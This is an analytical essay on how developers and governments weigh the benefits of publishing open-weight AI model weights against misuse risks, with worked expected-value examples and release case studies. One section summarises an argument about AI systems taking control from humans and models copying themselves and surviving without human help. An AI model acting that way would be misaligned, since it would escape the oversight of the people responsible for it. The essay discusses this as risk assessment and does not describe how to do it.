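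If a developer counts the medical versions that hospitals will make by fine-tuning its model as a benefit of release, it should also count the harmful versions that others will make as a risk.

In a review published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov and colleagues argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the risks specific to open-weight ones. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four of their criteria for what they call proportional evaluation. A model that falls short of these criteria may still be harmless, especially if it is small or well behind the frontier. But the result suggests that most developers publish weights without the evidence they would need for a sound estimate of P.

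Better testing would not remove all of the uncertainty. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate the worst that a realistic attacker could make a model do. Testers who fail to bring out a dangerous ability may have had less time or skill than a determined group would. Tse and colleagues conclude that risk estimates for open-weight models need wider ranges than estimates for models behind a controlled service.

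Developers can lower the top of the range by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment cited in the Singapore Consensus, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning related abilities later as standard safeguards did. A user can still give the filtered model dangerous information to work with.

### Frequent gains and rare disasters

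The benefits of a release are mostly small and spread across many people, and evaluators can observe some of them. The harms that worry people most might happen once or never. NTIA called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict future models' performance exactly.

A record without disasters provides only limited evidence about the risk of rare harms. Suppose people had published 300 open-weight models and none had led to a disaster. If each release carried the same independent chance of one, that chance could still be as high as 1%, because 300 releases would then pass without a disaster about 5% of the time. The record provides even less evidence about the next release, which will probably be more capable than most of the 300.

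Some harms are frequent enough to count. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers could use police and hotline records to estimate harms like this much as they estimate benefits, including by comparing these models with the tools offenders used before.

For the rare harms, evaluators use substitutes such as scores on biology questions. These scores measure ability, but P also depends on how many people want to cause the harm, whether they can do the steps that a model can't help with, and whether someone stops them. So a high score, like a model's pass on a medical exam, shows that the model might help but not how much.

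Evaluators also tend to use a worst case for risk and an average or best case for benefit. Testing the strongest harmful version of a model makes sense because a single capable group could cause a disaster, while a large benefit usually requires thousands of ordinary users to succeed. Evaluators go wrong when they treat the result as the expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by the chance that somebody makes the harmful version, uses it and succeeds where they would otherwise have failed. The opposite mistake is to compare everything a model might do for medicine with only the harms that people have already documented.

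### Ranges for both sides

In the hospital example, if a substitute is due in six months for both hospitals and attackers, the benefit is lowest when the 100 hospitals without a model don't adopt this one. It is highest when the model saves each hospital 1,200 hours a month instead of 1,000.

Suppose the release also helps criminals carry out two kinds of attack. It adds between 2 and 40 ordinary intrusions a month, with a middle estimate of 10, and each costs the victim $50,000. It also raises the chance of a severe attack on a national network, which would cost $10 billion. Experts put the added chance between one in 10 million and one in 1,000 each month, with a middle estimate of one in 100,000.

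| Over six months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staff hours saved | $54 million | $114 million | $162 million |
| Expected loss from ordinary intrusions | $0.6 million | $3 million | $12 million |
| Expected loss from a severe attack | $6,000 | $600,000 | $60 million |

The $10 billion is the loss if the attack happens, so it should be multiplied by the added chance of the attack before it is compared with the benefit. The middle benefit is 190 times the middle expected loss from that attack, but comparing it with the full $10 billion would make the release appear 88 times as harmful as it is useful.

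The middle estimate can also mislead, because it isn't the average. If the experts consider their three estimates of the chance equally likely, the average is about one in 3,000 a month, and the expected loss over six months is $20 million, about 34 times the middle figure. Almost all of that $20 million comes from the highest estimate, one in 1,000 a month. Averaging the three benefit figures gives $110 million, close to the middle one. An evaluator should therefore use a spare week to check whether one in 1,000 is credible, rather than to measure staff hours more precisely.

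Some uncertainties affect both the benefit and risk estimates. If the substitute took nine months for everyone, every figure in the table would rise by half. The developer should publish the assumptions behind each end of each range, so that readers can change any they disagree with and recalculate.

### Many releases together

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable alone. By mid-2026, the tracker mentioned earlier had counted 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier one. If each had added a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster, together they would have added a chance of about 2.3%.

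The choice of baseline can also hide an increase in risk. Suppose ten releases in a row each score three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. Every developer truthfully reports a small change, while the best available score rises from 40 to 70. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from biology in August 2025, when the leading open-weight models scored about the same as one another but the best models were within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts. Developers should report the absolute score, the change since a fixed date, and the change since the last release.

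Adding up the developers' own estimates doesn't solve the problem. If two equally capable models were published on the same day, each would count as adding no risk, just as each added no benefit in the hospital example.

NTIA suggested watching the leading closed models for early signs of danger. If a dangerous ability appeared in one of them, a government would have about four months to prepare before open-weight models caught up, based on the recent average lag.

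Small benefits can add up in the same way. An additional capable open-weight model may save a hospital very little, but a steady supply of such models can keep prices down and give the hospital a reason to train staff to run them. Flaws that defenders fix using one model stay fixed when attackers get the next. An evaluator who adds up the risks of 23 releases should therefore also add up their benefits, including any improvements to defences.

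## Methods for weighing benefit against risk

Once a developer has stated the benefit and the added risk in the same unit, it still needs a way to decide. Methods for doing so can be compared using the hospital example, in which publishing the weights is worth $114 million if a substitute is due in six months. Suppose the release could cause only one kind of harm, an attack that costs $10 billion, and the developer can publish the weights, stage the release or withhold the model.

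### Expected value and the break-even probability

An expected-value calculation multiplies the cost of the harm by the chance of it that the release adds, and subtracts the result from the benefit. Publishing beats withholding as long as the added chance is below the break-even probability:

p = B ÷ L

The break-even probability, p, is B ÷ L, where B is the marginal benefit and L is the loss if the harm happens. In the example, p is $114 million ÷ $10 billion, or 1.14%. The developer only needs to know whether the chance of harm is above or below 1.14%. With the low and high estimates of the benefit, $54 million and $162 million, the break-even probability is 0.54% or 1.62%.

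For a harm that costs $1 trillion, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 8,800. Past releases can't show whether the true chance is that low, because that would take about 26,000 releases without a disaster.

Developers can also choose an option between publishing and withholding, such as a staged release. Suppose a staged release keeps 80% of the benefit, because most of the hospitals pass the vetting, and removes 90% of the risk. The table shows the benefit minus the expected loss, in millions of dollars.

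| Added chance of the harm if the developer publishes | Publish | Stage | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 104 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 64 | 86 | 0 |
| 2% | −86 | 71 | 0 |
| 10% | −886 | −9 | 0 |

A staged release gives up $22.8 million of benefit and removes 90% of the expected loss. It is therefore better than publishing when the added chance is above about 0.25%, and better than withholding when it is below about 9.1%. A developer that compared only publishing and withholding would publish at an added chance of 1%, although a staged release would be worth almost six times as much.

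Staging may remove less than 90% of the risk, because hospitals that must run the model themselves need copies of the weights, and copies can leak, as the first LLaMA models did. If staging removed half the risk, it would be better than publishing only above about 0.46%.

The experts' middle estimate in the earlier example, one in 100,000 a month, comes to 0.006% over six months, so the developer should publish. The average of their three estimates is 0.2%, which narrowly favours publishing, and the highest is 0.6%, which favours staging. The decision therefore depends on how much weight the developer gives the highest estimate.

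Expected value also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A government that would struggle to recover from a $10 billion loss could reasonably consider the 0.1% chance worse. If it counted each dollar of such a loss three times, the break-even probability would fall from 1.14% to 0.38%.

### Rules that need no probability

Sometimes nobody can estimate the chance well enough to tell whether it is above or below the break-even probability. A working group of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016), compared several decision rules in a draft report on whether to fund dangerous research on viruses. The table applies some of them to the hospital example.

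| Rule | How it works | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax | Pick the option with the best possible outcome | Publish, since the best outcome is $114 million and no attack |
| Maximin | Pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad | Withhold, since publishing and staging could both lead to the attack |
| Precautionary | Take reasonable steps against any plausible serious risk | Stage, or withhold until there is good evidence of safety |
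| Permissive | Go ahead unless the activity clearly causes harm | Publish |
| Planned adaptation | Start with controls, collect data and revise | Stage, then widen access if the data are reassuring |

Maximax ignores harm, and NSABB thought it unsuitable for science policy. Maximin would block almost any new technology, because nearly all of them could conceivably lead to a disaster. The precautionary rule is more moderate than its reputation. In NSABB's version, a risk is plausible if there is some scientific evidence that it could happen, and the response should be proportionate to the risk.

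Planned adaptation works best for activities that people can restrict later, such as a kind of experiment that a government can stop funding. Developers can't take back published weights, so for open-weight models the adaptation has to happen before publication.

### Zones and red lines

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI uses thresholds. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a model on four dimensions.

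| Dimension | What it covers | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | The 400 hospitals, plus any other machine that can run the model |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with a developer's resources | Criminals who want to attack a national network |
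| Enabling capability | What the model can do after a skilled group has modified it | Finding and using flaws in the network's software |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | How quickly the network's operators repair flaws and restore service |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger the release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount, so the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. Resilience also varies between countries, and published weights reach all of them, so a developer should presumably consider the least prepared places that an attack could hit.

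Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement on the four dimensions to a separate test for each. They also argue that an open-weight model should cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor or block users. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Decision | Benefit to the hospitals over six months |
|---|---|---|
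| Green (broadly acceptable) | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring | $114 million |
| Yellow (tolerable) | Stage the release, vet users, or offer a service while evaluation continues | $91 million if staging keeps 80% |
| Red (unacceptable) | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation | None during the suspension |

A model is in the green zone only if its risk is acceptable even after other people strip its safeguards. It enters the red zone if it crosses a red line, such as a set level of danger from cyberattacks or biological weapons.

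Below the red line, Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit when choosing how to release a model. Above it, the developer suspends the release however much the model would save the hospitals. The exception is a benefit to defence. Tse and colleagues argue that published weights can make society more resilient by helping defenders, but only if defences improve faster than attackers do. Helping network operators repair flaws might therefore keep a model out of the red zone, but saving staff time would not.

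The main argument for such a veto is that the probabilities in an expected-value calculation are often guesses made by a developer that wants to publish. Changing an estimate from one in 1,000 a month to one in 10,000 can reverse the decision, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the change wrong. A limit that the developer set before building the model is harder to adjust. Some people would add that no number of saved staff hours can justify exposing bystanders to a risk of mass death.

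A veto can also cost far more than the expected loss it avoids. If publishing a model above the line adds a 0.1% chance of the $10 billion attack, the veto gives up $114 million of benefit to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. It also treats two nearly identical models very differently if one is just above the line and the other just below.

In *Gain-of-Function Research*, the bioethicist Selgelid (2016) proposed a framework for judging dangerous research on viruses. It places each study on a spectrum, rather than on one side of a sharp line, according to eight considerations, including how important the question is, how manageable the risks are and how fairly people share the benefits and burdens. On his view, a more beneficial study can justify accepting risks that are harder to manage.

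Vetoes can also block releases that add no risk. If an equally dangerous Chinese model is already free to download, a new model would help the 50 hospitals that can't use Chinese models without helping attackers. Tse and colleagues do recommend comparing a model with existing ones, so the result would depend on whether the developer applied the red line to the model's total danger or only to the danger it adds.

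A veto still weighs benefit against risk, because whoever draws the red line has to decide in advance how much benefit is worth giving up. Suppose that no single release could plausibly add more than $1 billion of benefit beyond the baseline. A red line at a 0.1% added chance of a $1 trillion harm would then never block a release that an expected-value calculation would approve, because the added expected harm at that line is already $1 billion. Vetoes are therefore easiest to defend for the largest harms and much harder for a $10 billion attack.

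### The value of waiting

These comparisons all assume that the developer decides with what it knows today. It could instead delay publication by three months for testing. The substitute would still arrive on the same date, so the delay would cost the hospitals half of the benefit, or $57 million. The delay is worthwhile if testing has more than a 0.57% chance ($57 million ÷ $10 billion) of finding, and so preventing, a $10 billion harm that would otherwise be certain.

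That 0.57% threshold applies to the chance that the model has the dangerous ability multiplied by the chance that the tests would find it. If there is a 1% chance that the model has the ability, tests that would find it 80% of the time are worth the delay (1% × 80% = 0.8%), but tests that would find it half the time are not (1% × 50% = 0.5%).

Suppose that the chance is 1% and that the tests would always find the ability.

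| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $114 million − 1% × $10 billion = $14 million |
| Withhold for good | 0 |
| Test for three months, then publish if the model passes | 99% × $57 million = $56.4 million |

Publishing now passes the break-even test, because 1% is below 1.14%, but waiting is worth $42.4 million more, a difference called the option value of waiting.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this reasoning in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. Someone who compares only the average results of building and preserving will build too often, because preserving the land keeps both choices open. Publishing weights, like building, closes off the choice to hold back.

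Waiting has option value only if the developer learns something that could change its decision. If the chance of the attack is spread evenly over the six months and nobody runs any tests, a three-month delay halves both the benefit and the risk. Publishing would then be worth $7 million after the delay, compared with $14 million now.

Developers can reduce the cost of waiting by giving vetted hospitals access during the tests. If this preserved 80% of the benefit over those three months, the delay would cost $11.4 million instead of $57 million. If it also added no risk, the tests would need only about a 0.11% chance of averting the harm to justify the delay.

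### Scoring on several criteria

Many organisations prefer to score each option on several criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. This lets them include benefits they can't convert to dollars, such as independence from a foreign supplier.

Suppose a panel scores the three options from 0 to 100 on benefit and safety.

| Option | Benefit | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with five-sixths of the weight on benefit |
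|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 100 | 0 | 50 | 83.3 |
| Stage | 80 | 90 | 85 | 81.7 |
| Withhold | 0 | 100 | 50 | 16.7 |

Publishing ranks first only if benefit gets more than about 82% of the weight, and withholding ranks first only if benefit gets less than about 11%. Staging ranks first for any weight in between.

The scores leave out the size and probability of the harm, so they support staging less strongly than they appear to. The panel would give publishing 0 for safety and withholding 100 whether the possible harm was $10 million or $10 trillion. The weights have to account for size and probability, so the panel should ask how much going from 0 to 100 is worth on each criterion. In the hospital example, it is worth $114 million on benefit and the added chance of harm times $10 billion on safety. If the added chance is 0.25%, the point at which publishing and staging tie in the expected-value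 calculation, benefit gets 82% of the weight. A panel that chooses weights is therefore also assuming a probability of harm, even if it doesn't state one.

Splitting one criterion into several can also change the result. A panel might score benefits to science, health care, the economy, security and access separately, add safety as a sixth criterion, and weight all six equally. Benefit would then get five-sixths of the weight, even though nobody on the panel had decided that it matters five times as much as safety. If publishing scored 100 and staging 80 on each of the five benefits, publishing would narrowly win.

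The same problem exists within a benefit score. If the score is an average of benchmark questions, it treats every question as equally valuable to society. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model what happens when a laboratory trains its models to raise such an average. The loss to society depends on how closely each question matches what people value, how cheaply the laboratory can improve on it, and how much scores vary by chance between training runs. For a single question, the best weight is:

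v = w × x ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is the social value of improving on the question, x is how easily the laboratory can improve, s is the random variation in scores, and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. If w is 1 and r × s is 1, a question with x = 4 should get a weight of 0.8 and one with x = 1 should get 0.5.

Haupt and colleagues examined questions from OLMES, a standard set of language-model tests, using a survey of 1,500 workers as their measure of social value. They matched questions to the kinds of work activity each tests. Only 6% of the matches were with activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance. In one comparison, for each of the 52 mathematics questions, there was a general-knowledge question that matched workers' wishes better.

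These results don't show that mathematics is unimportant, because workers' preferences leave out benefits to consumers, patients and scientific discovery, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured ease of improvement and random variation on models far smaller than the leading ones, and used a language model to match questions to activities.

For a release decision about a finished model, the social value of each question matters more than how easily a laboratory could improve the model's performance on it, because training is over. A developer could ask clinicians how many staff hours a correct answer to each kind of question would save, and weight the questions by those estimates. But if release decisions regularly used the resulting score, developers would start training models to raise it, and the other parts of the formula would matter too.

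### The drug regulator's table

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has to weigh benefits against risks when it decides whether to approve a medicine. According to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), its reviewers complete a table with four rows: the condition, current treatments, the benefit, and the risk and how to manage it. For each row, they record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another, and then they write an overall conclusion. The method is qualitative, so the reviewers don't have to combine everything into one number.

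A developer could adapt the table to the hospital example.

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 400 hospitals must run models themselves, and 100 of them use none. It is unclear why. | The need is clear at 300 hospitals and uncertain at 100 |
| Current options | An older model saves 700 hours a month. A substitute is due in about six months. | The new model adds 300 hours a month at most of the hospitals |
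| Benefit | $54 million to $162 million | Worth having even at the low end |
| Risk and its management | The added chance of a $10 billion attack is between one in 10 million and one in 1,000 a month. The developer can't recall the weights. | Stage the release unless the highest estimate turns out to be wrong |

This format makes it harder for a developer to forget the baseline, because current options have their own row. It also ties the acceptable level of risk to the need. The FDA accepts more risk and uncertainty for a serious disease with no good treatment than for a mild one that several medicines already treat. By the same reasoning, releasing a model for clinics with no usable AI could justify more risk than releasing another general-purpose model for people who already have several.

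Two reviewers could fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether to publish, but it does let outsiders see where they disagree. According to Citeline's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*, a consultant's report found that FDA's tables explained its decisions well, although drug companies and others had trouble finding them.

The FDA has several tools that a developer loses by publishing weights. It can require a prominent warning, order further studies after approval, or limit approval to the patients who gain most. It sometimes refuses a drug that some patients would willingly take, because the drug would do more harm than good across all the patients who would get it. If it can identify the patients who would benefit, it can approve the drug for them alone. A developer can similarly use structured access to limit an AI model to particular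 hospitals, but can't do so after publishing the weights.

Patients usually bear most of the risk of the medicines they take, but releasing a model can also put people who never use it at risk. Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison than most medicines. When FDA assesses them, it also counts misuse, addiction and overdose among people other than the patients.

### The gain-of-function assessment

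Biology has a precedent for weighing the benefits of research against the risk of a rare disaster. Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other pathogens in ways that could make them more infectious or more harmful, usually to help people prepare for outbreaks. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of this research. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the research's risks and benefits. The December 2015 draft was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

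Gryphon could model the risk of an accident as a series of events, from a mistake in the laboratory to an infection, a local outbreak and a pandemic, and had methods for estimating most of the steps. Benefits also came in steps, from a discovery to a better vaccine to fewer deaths, but the firm couldn't estimate those in the same way. Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, called the benefit analysis "largely qualitative". They described the barriers to each benefit, such as the need for a regulator to license a new kind of vaccine strain, instead of giving probabilities.

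Gryphon chose a sensible baseline for benefits by asking what gain-of-function research could achieve that other approaches could not, or could achieve only more slowly. NSABB praised this part of the work and said it might be the best anyone could do with the available information. But it also found that Gryphon had not estimated how likely each benefit was or how large it might be. Because the risks and benefits were not in comparable terms, nobody could weigh them directly against each other for a proposed project.

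Gryphon lacked data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it mostly estimated how much a modified virus would raise the risk compared with an unmodified one. In a later presentation, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) concluded that such estimates can show whether a laboratory needs extra precautions, but not whether the risk is worth the benefit.

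In the hospital example, suppose tests indicate that publishing a model would make the $10 billion attack ten times as likely. If the chance rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the expected loss rises by $90,000 and the release is clearly worthwhile. If the chance rises from 0.2% to 2%, the expected loss rises by $180 million, well above the $114 million benefit. A developer that reports only the tenfold increase therefore hasn't given enough information to decide whether to release the model.

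The choice of baseline also mattered. Gryphon first compared modified pandemic flu viruses with the 1918 strain, which is so dangerous that most changes seemed to add little risk. NSABB pointed out that the same changes would have looked much riskier compared with a milder strain. An AI developer's choice of baseline affects its risk estimates in the same way.

Developers should estimate the chance and size of each benefit as carefully as they estimate the risk, even if the ranges are wide. If they can't, Gryphon's list of barriers is a reasonable fallback. The 100 hospitals that use no model might lack a server, staff to install the model, or permission to use it. Counting how many hospitals face each barrier would narrow the $54 million to $114 million range.

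### Greenblatt's argument for accepting deaths from misuse

A release can also help prevent a much larger harm than it causes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), a forum post published soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt asks whether publishing the weights of models with that ability would be bad.

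Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase about three times as large or some much deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and that a few extreme events could account for much of the harm.

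At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large, since they would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1%. If nothing else mattered, he would consider such releases harmful.

But he also thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that advanced AI systems will take control from humans, and that perhaps 20% of humanity will die from this and other causes. Open-weight models could reduce that danger by letting researchers outside AI companies modify advanced models and study their internals, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He believes this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from misuse.

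The argument requires very little risk reduction. A hundred thousand deaths is about 0.0012% of the world's population, so a year of publishing such models would save lives overall if it reduced the expected share of people killed from 20% to just below 19.9988%. Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also increase the danger, for example by helping outside researchers make AI more capable. An increase from 20% to 20.0012% would double the hundred thousand deaths instead of offsetting them.

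The argument also depends heavily on the 20%. For someone who expects 0.2% of humanity to die in this way, publishing the weights would have to reduce the danger by about 0.6% each year, instead of 0.006%, to offset the deaths. Greenblatt agrees that the trade would probably not be worthwhile if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks well. He also says the benefit would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Structured access might therefore provide much of the benefit without the deaths.

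His figure of 100,000 deaths covers all models with this ability, so it can't be attributed to a single release. If several such models are already available, another adds few deaths but also little to safety research.

Greenblatt thinks publishing weights will probably become harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly (perhaps making progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast), or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Risks from biological weapons would also rise sharply if models could help develop new ones. He recommends removing dangerous virology text from training data, which he guesses could cut the risk to a half or a third. He also recommends much stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which he thinks could eliminate most of the risk at the level of ability he discusses.

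One reader compared the estimate with deaths from epidemics and pandemics between 1900 and 2023, which averaged 0.0287% of the world's population each year, equivalent to about 2.36 million people a year today. The extra 100,000 deaths would increase that toll by about 4%, and the reader had little idea whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys, but thought they weren't public yet. Outsiders therefore could not check the most important number in the argument.

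Greenblatt doesn't recommend publishing the weights. He describes doing so as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and says he won't campaign for it. But he thinks people who worry most about AI taking control shouldn't campaign against it, partly because the fight would use up political influence.

### Who gains, who is harmed and who decides

In the hospital example, the 400 hospitals gain an average of $285,000 each, while the attack would harm people who may never have heard of the model. An expected-value calculation adds these gains and harms together as if they happened to the same person. Selgelid argues that a risk is harder to justify if it falls on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody compensates them for the harm. NSABB adds that when research could cause a pandemic, governments should consider fairness on a global scale. The same applies to published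 weights because they cross borders immediately.

Compensation could remove part of the unfairness. At an added chance of 0.1%, insurance that paid every victim in full would cost about $10 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. That is $25,000 per hospital, so each would keep most of its gain. Compensation would not work for a $1 trillion harm, which is probably too large for any insurer to cover, or for deaths, which money can't undo.

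The developer is badly placed to judge these questions alone. It doesn't receive the hospitals' $114 million and probably wouldn't pay for the damage from a $10 billion attack. Its reasons for publishing, such as a better reputation or more customers for its other products, have little to do with either figure. Greenblatt says that a company that published a model with a reasonable chance of helping amateurs make biological weapons would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

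Selgelid similarly wants decisions to reflect the public's values, how important people consider each one, and the risks they are willing to take. Specialists could therefore estimate the benefit, the loss and the added chance of that loss, while the public or its representatives decide how many saved hours are worth a life and whether harm to bystanders should count for more. People will probably find it easier to answer a concrete question than to choose abstract weights. For example, a citizens' assembly could consider whether it would accept a one-in-400 chance of a $10 billion attack in return for 1.14 million hours of hospital staff time.

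Outsiders also need to see how the judges reached their decision. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the US health department does not always share key information from its risk reviews of research on dangerous pathogens. The department tells other federal bodies, but not the public, how many projects there are and what risks they involve. AI developers could publish the benefit, the added chance of harm and the loss they assumed, without describing how to carry out an attack. Readers could then substitute their own figures and see whether the decision would change.

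## How developers and governments have weighed benefits in practice

Developers who publicly explain a release have usually measured its dangers with tests but described its benefits without measuring them. Governments have done little to measure either.

### gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers ran worst-case tests in hacking and biology. They concluded that the release might slightly raise the biological ability available in open-weight models but would not advance it substantially. They said this finding contributed to the decision to publish. Tse and colleagues cite these tests as an example of how to estimate added risk.

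OpenAI published its reasoning on the risks of releasing gpt-oss, but had no equivalent study of the benefits. It reported general benchmark scores, which measure capability. An open-weight Chinese model had already scored higher on Epoch AI's index, so any added benefit from gpt-oss had to come from something other than a higher score. gpt-oss-120b can run on a single data-centre processor, and organisations that rule out Chinese models could use it. Before release, OpenAI could have surveyed such organisations on which models they ran and tested gpt-oss against those models.

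Later data are hard to interpret without such a forecast. Dunivin found that most of the 2026 research papers using gpt-oss used it alongside other models. That is a poor result if OpenAI expected researchers to depend on the model, but a good one if it expected them to use it mainly for comparison. OpenAI's risk finding also limits the benefits it can claim. If gpt-oss added little danger because similar models were already available, it probably added little general ability for the same reason.

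### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, only its security partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights (quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

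As evidence of benefit, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source software projects, and rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high. The list is better evidence than most developers offer, but it counts flaws found, and defenders benefit only when someone fixes them. Z.ai found the flaws by running the models itself, and it offers to scan open-source projects on request. Neither requires publishing the weights. The benefit of publishing them is what they add for defenders who can't use that service, for example because their code is confidential, and Z.ai didn't estimate it.

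The *GLM-5.3* model card lists scores on three hacking tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure how well it turns flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (% solved) | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym (solved in six hours, out of 869) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |
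| ExploitBench (average score) | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The right baseline for the weights is Kimi K3, which people could already download. GLM-5.3 scored only about 6% higher than Kimi K3 at finding flaws, but solved 86% more attack tasks. The release therefore improved people's ability to write attacks, which attackers need most, much more than their ability to find flaws, which Z.ai advertised to defenders. However, Z.ai ran the first two tests on its own model, once each, and the CyberGym scores are so close that the test may no longer distinguish good models well. Defenders also write attacks, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair first.

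The choice of benchmark also affects how carefully a developer would examine the model. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter checks for models well below them. GLM-5.3 would get the most intensive testing if judged by CyberGym, but less if judged by ExploitGym, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many tasks as it did.

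With a substitute due in two to four months, a two-week delay loses roughly an eighth to a quarter of the benefit, minus whatever the partners gain in the meantime. The delay was worthwhile only if the evaluation could have changed Z.ai's decision, and outsiders can't judge whether it could have because the model card gives no results from it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, but outsiders don't know whether Z.ai and its partners had already found this in August.

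OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this permanent restriction with Z.ai's temporary one. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once it had published the weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Evo 2

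Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November, after removing cyberattack material from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

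Defenders lose some of the same ability. Security teams that attack their own networks to find weaknesses need a model that knows how attacks work, as do engineers working out what malicious software does. Tse and colleagues report studies in which filtering training data did not harm a model's performance on unrelated tasks, but these defensive tasks are closely related to the removed material. They also say researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities, so Moonshot couldn't have predicted how much ability defenders would lose. A developer with filtered and unfiltered versions of a model can measure the loss by giving both the same defensive tasks, such as writing detection rules, repairing flaws and analysing malicious software.

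If the filtered version scored 9.5 points lower on attacks and one point lower on defensive tasks, the filter would be worthwhile. If it scored 9.5 points lower on both, the filter would have made the model weaker at security without favouring defenders.

Anyone could already download GLM-5.3 when Moonshot published its own model's weights. To the extent that GLM-5.3 has the capabilities the filter removed, the filter took little away from defenders and did little to stop attackers.

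Evo 2 is a clearer example because its developers could identify exactly which data to leave out. The model was trained on DNA instead of text, and researchers use it to predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released it in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data. They excluded from training the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. When they tested the model on proteins from human viruses, its predictions of the effects of mutations were about as accurate as random guessing.

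The laboratories that lose out are easy to identify. One studying a crop virus or tracking mutations in influenza gains almost nothing from Evo 2, while one studying inherited cancer risk in human genes loses little or nothing. A developer can therefore remove the virus laboratories from N, the number of adopters, without changing the rest of the estimate. Cyberattack material is harder to separate because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

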